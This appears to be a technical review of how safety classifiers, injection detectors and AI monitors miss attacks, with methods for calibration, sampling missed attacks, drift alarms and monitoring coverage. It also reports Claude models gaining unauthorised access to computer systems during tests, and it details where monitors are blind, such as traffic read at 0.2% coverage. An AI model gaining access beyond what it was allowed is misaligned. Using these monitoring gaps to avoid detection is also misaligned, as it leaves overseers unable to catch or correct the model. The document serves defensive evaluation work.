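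Feng and colleagues trained five guards on the same data and used the highest of the five scores. The group caught an average of 29.5% across the seven failure types, slightly less than the single guard's 31.3%, because the five outputs were highly correlated. Faulkner and colleagues likewise found failures that their correctness models shared, so adding more models wouldn't necessarily catch the remaining errors.

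Combining detectors trained on different attacks is more promising. In Liu's October 2026 comparison of injection detectors, PIGuard missed 98% of attacks in AgentDojo but only 5% in BIPIA, while Horizon-Labs's detector missed 18% in AgentDojo and 62% in BIPIA. A pair that flags whatever either detector flags can't miss more attacks than the better of the two, so together they would have missed at most 18% in AgentDojo and 5% in BIPIA, and raised false alarms at a rate of no more than 2%. These figures depend on setting a separate threshold for each benchmark, and PIGuard's training data included other examples from BIPIA.

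An evaluator can check whether a second detector is redundant by counting how many of the first detector's misses it catches in each slice. The second detector's overall miss rate doesn't measure redundancy, because that detector may catch mainly attacks that the first already detects.

### Retraining on more formats

Retraining can change which errors a model makes. Hu tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before answering. It had a lower false-alarm rate than the ordinary version (17% compared with 85%) but a higher miss rate (21% compared with 8%). A retrained detector therefore needs a complete new evaluation, even if its overall accuracy has improved.

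A guard trained on chat prompts may fail when the same harmful request appears in a record of an agent's actions. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, replies, conversations and records of one or more agents at work, then used these versions to retrain the smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters. It added two terms to the usual classification loss. One makes the model's internal representations of different versions of a case more alike, and the other corrects its confidence.

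The confidence term compares *c*, the model's confidence in its verdict on one version, with *r*, the average probability it gives the correct label on other versions of the same case:

$$\mathcal{L}=0.2\,\max(0,\;c-r-0.05)^2+0.1\,\max(0,\;r-c-0.05)^2$$

A gap of up to 0.05 has no penalty. Beyond that, overconfidence has twice the weight of underconfidence. If the model is 99% confident about one version and gives the correct label an average probability of 0.30 on the others, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.64², or 0.08.

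This term treats misses and false alarms the same way, because *c* is the confidence in whichever label the model chose. It can also be zero for a confident miss. For example, if the model labels a harmful agent record safe with 99% confidence but gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every other version of the case, *c* equals *r*. The classification loss still penalises the miss, but the confidence term adds a penalty only when the model also does poorly on other versions of the case.

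Pham and colleagues tested the result on three benchmarks with formats or safety policies that were not in the training data. ATBench and PolicyGuardBench contain records of agents at work, and PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench supply a policy with each case.

| Benchmark | F1, original | F1, retrained | ECE, original | ECE, retrained | ECE, retrained without the confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
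| ATBench | 9.8% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 7.9% | 26.4% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 4.3% | 64.8% | 41.4% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| DynaBench | 56.7% | 74.9% | 39.5% | 5.9% | 25.4% |

Leaving out the confidence term changed F1 by no more than about 2 points, so the improvement in detection came from the new data and the other training terms. The confidence term mainly improved calibration. Average ECE on these benchmarks was 7.9% with it, compared with 18.5% with temperature scaling. The retrained model performed about as well as the original on ordinary prompts and replies.

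Pham and colleagues also checked whether a deferral rule would still work after the change of format, which Hu's experiment did not test. They chose a confidence cut-off that kept at least 80% of decisions on familiar data and deferred the rest, then applied the same cut-off to the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Decisions kept, without the confidence term | F1 on those kept | Decisions kept, with the term | F1 on those kept |
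|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 87.5% | 73% | 75.0% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 79.9% | 78% | 67.2% |
| DynaBench | 41% | 85.4% | 76% | 82.3% |

The confidence term held the share of decisions deferred close to the plan, while without it most decisions would have gone to a reviewer. But F1 on the decisions kept was lower with the term, and an F1 of 67.2% means almost one error for every harmful item caught. A predictable workload for reviewers therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining decisions are safe to automate. The test doesn't show which version ranks its errors better, because the two kept very different shares of decisions.

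Broader training helps mainly with the cases it covers. When Pham and colleagues added training cases based on PolicyGuardBench's policies, F1 rose by 5.5 points on that benchmark but by less than half a point on the other two. Feng and colleagues added six of their seven failure types to a guard's training data and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six guards, each trained on one extra type, counting a case as flagged if any of the six flagged it. The two approaches did about equally well on most held-out types, but the single guard did clearly better on a few, including scheming and hidden tool calls.

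### Scoring how well each label explains the text

Lek and colleagues changed what the guard predicts. An ordinary language-model guard reads the text and predicts the label, so it can learn to rely on a few telling words. LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the text is under each label and compares the two:

$$s=\ln P(\text{text}\mid\text{unsafe})-\ln P(\text{text}\mid\text{safe}),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

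To estimate each probability, the model hides about 15% of the words at random and predicts them from the rest of the text and the label. It does this three times for each of the two labels, so one decision takes six passes through the model. A word that is equally likely under both labels has no effect on *s*.

The formula for *p* assumes that half of all inputs are unsafe. If the base rate of unsafe inputs is *μ*, Bayes' rule adds ln(*μ*/(1 − *μ*)) to *s*. At a base rate of 1%, this lowers *s* by 4.6, so a *p* of 0.5 becomes 0.01. The published calibration figures therefore won't apply unchanged where attacks are rare.

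On public benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. Its average F1 was slightly higher (84.9% against 82.8%), but its area under the precision-recall curve was slightly lower (92.7% against 94.1%). So it ranked inputs no better, but its scores worked better at a threshold of 0.5. It also correctly passed 88% of harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, compared with 80% for Qwen3Guard. The guards differ in base model and training data as well as method, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

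Lek and colleagues' rate of highly confident errors combines misses with false alarms, as do Pham and colleagues' F1 and ECE. The main results of both papers show better calibration, but not whether confident misses became less common. To find out, an evaluator would need the scores of missed attacks before and after retraining, at thresholds with the same false-alarm rate.

### Choosing a remedy

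The table matches each remedy to the failure it can address.

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Data needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Scores too extreme overall; recovers no misses at a threshold of 0.5 | Labelled examples from the same source | ECE fell 2.8 to 6.0 times with identical labels (Hu); small or mixed changes on other sources (Liu and colleagues) |
| Contextual or batch calibration | Misplaced threshold, but the new one may be worse | A blank input, or a batch of unlabelled inputs | ECE improved for some guards and worsened for others (Liu and colleagues) |
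| MCGrad | Scores wrong in particular slices; some discrimination failures if the features are informative | Labelled attacks and benign inputs in every slice | ECE improved for 86% of more than 120 Meta models (Tax and colleagues); effect on missed attacks unknown |
| Deferral | Misses that rank above most benign inputs | A review band set on similar traffic, and reviewers | Fewer errors for all six models, with misses and false alarms combined (Hu) |
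| Correctness model | Discrimination failure, if its errors differ from the guard's | Labelled guard decisions from other sources | Identified 61% to 72% of wrong decisions on unseen datasets (Faulkner and colleagues) |
| Detector of unfamiliar text | Misses on text unlike the training data | Safe training text, including unusual benign text | Average share caught across seven unfamiliar failure types rose from 31.3% to 39.2% (Feng and colleagues) |
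| Retraining on more formats | Discrimination failure on new formats | Labelled cases rewritten in several formats | Large F1 gains on three unseen benchmarks (Pham and colleagues) |
| Comparing how well each label explains the text | Overconfidence and reliance on telling words | Labelled examples and a new guard model | ECE of 0.0875 against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, with similar ranking (Lek and colleagues) |

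## Estimating misses after deployment

Attackers change their methods after a detector's release, so an operator also needs to estimate how many attacks the detector misses in use. The application's logs are a poor guide because reviewers usually examine the inputs that the detector flagged and rarely those that passed. After a month, the logs might contain thousands of confirmed attacks but only a handful of known misses, most of them discovered through a complaint or an incident.

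If *C* is the number of attacks the detector caught and *M* is the number it missed, the miss rate is *M*/(*C* + *M*). Reviewing flagged inputs gives *C* but not *M*. If *C* falls, either fewer attacks arrived or the detector missed more of them.

### Sampling the inputs that passed

An operator can estimate *M* by labelling a random sample of the inputs that passed, but attacks are usually too rare for a small sample to contain many. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 passed inputs are attacks, a sample of 2,000 contains two on average, and about one in seven such samples contains none.

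A second, different detector makes the sampling more efficient. Suppose it marks as suspicious 20,000 of the 1,000,000 inputs the classifier passed, and reviewers label 1,000 random inputs from the marked group and 1,000 from the rest.

| Group | Inputs | Labelled | Attacks found | Estimated attacks | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 20,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 760 to 1,310 |
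| Unmarked | 980,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2,940 |

The estimate weights each group by its size. If group *h* has $N_h$ inputs, and reviewers find $x_h$ attacks among the $n_h$ they label, then

$$\hat M=\sum_h N_h\,\frac{x_h}{n_h}=20{,}000\times\frac{50}{1{,}000}+980{,}000\times\frac{0}{1{,}000}=1{,}000$$

The upper limit for the unmarked group comes from the 3/*n* bound for a sample with no attacks. The usual standard-error formula would be badly misleading here because it assigns no uncertainty to a group in which reviewers found no attacks. It gives a standard error of about 138 attacks for the whole estimate.

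Most of the uncertainty comes from the unmarked group. Suppose reviewers also confirmed 4,000 attacks among the flagged inputs. The miss rate is 20% if the unmarked group contains no attacks and about 50% if it contains 2,940, the upper limit. Labelling more marked inputs can't narrow that gap. With 500 labels in the marked group and 1,500 in the unmarked group, the upper limit on unmarked attacks would fall to 1,960, while the range for marked attacks would widen only to about 680 to 1,460. Lowering the unmarked limit to 100 attacks would require labelling 29,400 unmarked inputs and finding them all benign.

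Labelling mistakes matter far more in the unmarked group, where each attack found adds 980 to the estimate, compared with 20 in the marked group. If reviewers wrongly label one benign input in 1,000 as an attack, they will add about 980 nonexistent attacks to the estimate, so a second person should check every attack found in the unmarked group. Reviewers can also overlook attacks, and the operator can measure how often by mixing known attacks into the sample.

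Another estimate needs no labels from the unmarked group, but it assumes that the second detector marks the same share of missed attacks as of caught ones. This is doubtful because detectors often miss the same attacks. Suppose the second detector marks 3,200 of the 4,000 attacks that the first one caught, or 80%. If it also marked 80% of the attacks that the first one missed, the 1,000 missed attacks it found would imply 1,250 misses in total. If it marked only 40% of them, the total would be 2,500.

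The second detector should use different information from the first. If an operator groups the passed inputs by the first detector's score alone, the confident misses end up in the lowest-scoring group with nearly all the benign inputs.

### Miss rates as attacks change

An estimate of the miss rate can also become outdated. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

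The timing of the attacks is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on a public website. Piet and colleagues chose each day's templates based on votes on the site, then added a harmful request to each. The speed of the decline therefore depends on their assumptions about how attackers choose templates. The set also leaves out multi-turn attacks, and the team assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

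Piet and colleagues then tried weekly self-training. Each week, the detector labelled the new inputs, and the team retrained it as if those labels were correct. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the self-trained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% for the unchanged one. A detector retrained on human labels also missed 0.3%.

Self-training handles confident misses poorly because each missed attack enters the training data as a benign example. It works only if the detector already recognises most new attacks. When the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month and was self-trained monthly, it missed 4.4% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false-alarm rate, compared with 4.5% without retraining and 0.2% when retrained with human labels. Retraining on only the most uncertain half of the data was no better than not retraining.

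The high share of attacks in the benchmark, about one input in six, also helps self-training. If only one input in 10,000 were an attack, a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would label about ten benign inputs as attacks for each real attack. Most of the inputs labeled as attacks in the next training round would then be benign.

The self-trained detector did badly on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the data, missing 90% and 86% of those that produced harmful replies. Piet and colleagues' second detector, Active Monitoring, missed 49% and 21%. It judges a prompt by its effect instead of its wording:

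1. A moderation service checks whether the language model's reply was harmful. If not, the process stops.
2. Another language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it contains.
3. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with ten known harmful requests and flags it if the replies contain at least five types of harm.

On the main data, Active Monitoring had a 1% false-alarm rate and caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies. It would be a useful second detector for sampling, but it can't replace the unmarked sample. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful reply, and Active Monitoring could detect three quarters of those. The other 57% of all misses would stay in the unmarked group, although most of them had not produced a harmful reply.

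### Searching for rare incidents

Developers also use second detectors. Anthropic, for example, says its safeguards include real-time classifiers that block dangerous uses and more powerful offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in relevant transcripts that it had left out of the scan. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this search flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

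The first stage has the same role as the second detector in the sampling example, and it marked a similar share of the records, about 2%. An incident without the signs it looked for would be among the 472 million transcripts that Claude didn't review. Random sampling would help little with events this rare. If people read 10,000 of the unreviewed transcripts and found no incidents, the upper limit on missed incidents would still be about 142,000.

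A better check is whether the search can find incidents that investigators already know about. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The test is also easy to pass if investigators used those incidents to design the search.

### Why average confidence is a poor alarm

Labelling takes time, so operators may want an alarm that uses only the detector's scores. Average confidence, one such signal, has the same dilution problem as pooled ECE. Suppose a detector gives every verdict 99% confidence and 1% of inputs are attacks. If its miss rate rises from 10% to 50%, average confidence stays at 99%. Even if its confidence on every attack dropped to 50%, the average would fall by only about half a percentage point.

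In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested average confidence on toxicity classifiers that take a language model's embeddings as input. They trained the classifiers on a balanced set of news-site comments, then changed the embeddings to imitate an update to the language model. AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

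The explanation starts with the classifier's logit. For an embedding *z*, weights *w*, a constant *b* and added noise *ε*, it is

$$m=w\cdot z+b+w\cdot\varepsilon$$

The noise can change the sign of *m* and so reverse the verdict. It doesn't systematically move *m* towards zero, so many wrong verdicts still have high confidence.

The size of the simulated change is much less realistic than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe noise of 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree. But their formula adds noise of that size to each of 896 dimensions of a vector of length 1, which turns it by about

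$$\arctan\bigl(0.02\sqrt{896}\bigr)\approx31^\circ$$

The 1-degree figure fits another of Sahoo and colleagues' methods, which moves every embedding by 0.02 in one fixed direction. That should add nearly the same amount to every logit and so hardly affect the ranking. But they report that AUROC also fell to around chance with this method at the largest drift, and their formula doesn't explain that drop.

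Some of the paper's error numbers are also inconsistent. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, so 48.3% of verdicts were wrong. If 72% of those errors had high confidence, they would make up 34.8% of all samples, but the paper gives 38.4%. It also reports calibration error rising from 1.2% to 22.6% in the text but from 6.1% to 26.9% in a figure.

The study illustrates how confidence can stay high after a classifier fails, but it isn't good evidence of how often real updates cause such failures. In Shire and Kim's tests of real model updates, AUROC hardly changed. An operator who knew the usual confidence level might also notice a fall from 0.85 to 0.73. Dilution is the stronger objection to average confidence, but Sahoo and colleagues' balanced data largely avoid it.

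### Alarms based on the spread of scores

A more sensitive alarm compares the whole distribution of scores with an earlier one. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D=\max_x\bigl|F_{\text{recent}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)\bigr|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below *x*. If 95% of reference scores but only 60% of recent scores are at or below 0.05, *D* is at least 0.35. The alarm goes off when *D* exceeds a threshold. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of benign prompts and chose a threshold that *D* exceeded at some point in only about 3% of them.

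The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four classifiers, five types of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each run had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 examples of a new kind, mostly harmful prompts. In 694 runs (86.8%), the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream with no change. The other 106 runs had false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay between the change and the alarm was about 40 inputs.

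These results don't show that the alarm detects a rise in misses. The traffic changed from entirely benign to mostly harmful, so even a classifier that caught every attack would have produced very different scores after the change. For one type of change, the software truncated long texts so early that 200 of the 300 examples contained only harmless filler, but the alarm still went off.

Confident misses are especially hard to detect this way because their scores resemble those of benign inputs. Leong also ran the monitor on 22 attacks that one of the classifiers, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had scored as safe. The alarm failed in 38 of 40 runs. The sample is small, but a simple calculation also suggests that such misses are hard to detect. If attacks make up 1% of traffic, a change in their scores can alter *D* by at most about 0.01, while *D* between two sets of 100 scores from identical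 traffic averages about 0.12.

False alarms are another problem, occurring on 2.0% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt benign streams, depending on the classifier. If longer traffic behaved like a series of such streams, an operator could expect roughly 40 to 190 false alarms per million inputs. A mixture of benign sources, including code and creative writing, raised DeBERTa's rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative mixture lowered it to 2.6%.

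### What a conformal guarantee covers

Leong also tested conformal prediction as a way to decide which inputs to defer after an alarm. This method gives each input a set of possible labels instead of a single verdict. It computes 1 minus the probability of the correct label for each example in a labelled calibration set, then finds a cut-off that about 90% of these values don't exceed. For a new input, it keeps every label whose value doesn't exceed the cut-off. The system decides automatically if exactly one label remains and defers otherwise.

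The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time only if the new inputs and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they could have arrived in any order. A change in attacks breaks this assumption. Statisticians can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic, but only if they know the right weights and the relation between text and label stays the same.

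Leong's version has no such guarantee. It estimates the weights, limits their size, and gives each new input a fixed weight. Its calibration examples were all benign, while the inputs after the change were all labelled harmful. The table shows how often the set contained the correct label when the new inputs were paraphrased harmful prompts.

| Classifier | Before the change | After | After, with reweighting |
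|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40% | 79% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 18% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19% | 20% |

Reweighting failed for three classifiers because the old and new embeddings were so easy to tell apart that every calibration example received the minimum weight. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped with another change, the arrival of public jailbreaks, raising the figure from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this test on the paraphrased prompts.

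Even a valid 90% guarantee would not limit the miss rate when attacks are rare, because it averages over all inputs. If attacks are 1% of traffic, the prediction sets could omit the correct label for every attack and still include it for 99% of inputs. Calibrating on attacks alone would address this, but the operator would need labelled attacks that resemble the new ones.

### What Anthropic discloses about its monitoring

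Deployed classifiers can also miss attacks because they never check the text. If a monitor reads a random share *s* of traffic and misses a share *m* of the harmful records it reads, then

$$\text{overall miss rate}=1-s(1-m)$$

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a 186-page company report, gives some values of *s*. These monitors look for misbehaviour by Anthropic's own models inside the company, after the fact. They cover all of one kind of traffic, 25% of another, and only 0.2% or 0.02% of some others. About 50 records a week reach human reviewers.

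At 25% coverage, a monitor that misses 10% of the harmful records it reads has an overall miss rate of 77.5%. At 0.2% coverage, even a perfect monitor would miss a single harmful record 99.8% of the time. Misbehaviour that continues over many records is easier to catch. The same monitor would have about an 18% chance of reading at least one of 100 harmful records. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic with 0.2% coverage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

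Readers need *m* as well as coverage figures to calculate a miss rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on evaluations of its offline monitors. Results on test records would give an estimate of *m*, but *m* may differ on real traffic. To help readers estimate *m* on real traffic, a developer could publish how many unflagged records people labelled, how it chose those records and how many problems they found.

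The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were switched off, and therefore caught nothing, on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. ai.rud.is explains that the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags, so the logs contained no record of what they would have caught.

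Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the stored conversations. It flagged 62 transcripts, excluding authorised safety testing, and the company found no worrying misuse in them. This is less reassuring if Sonnet 5 missed many harmful transcripts, and the number it missed can't be determined from the 62 it flagged.

Operators can detect some failures of this kind by counting inputs that received no valid score. Leong found that three reasoning models used as monitors returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each when limited to 16 tokens, because they ran out of tokens before answering. Software that replaces an empty answer with a default score can make this failure look like a real verdict.

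Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the company's efforts to reduce both misses and false alarms in a user-facing classifier. When the classifier flags a request, the system sends that request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would if the system refused outright, so the company can justify a lower threshold for flagging and miss fewer dangerous requests.

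Outside reviewers can check claims about monitoring, but only as far as their access allows. In early 2026, a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. ai.rud.is reports that this person found several new weaknesses and that Anthropic has fixed some of them.

METR's later assessment was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They agreed to the review before Anthropic published an update on independent evaluators, and they did not have the level of access to information that the update describes. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions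 and that METR's conclusions did not change.
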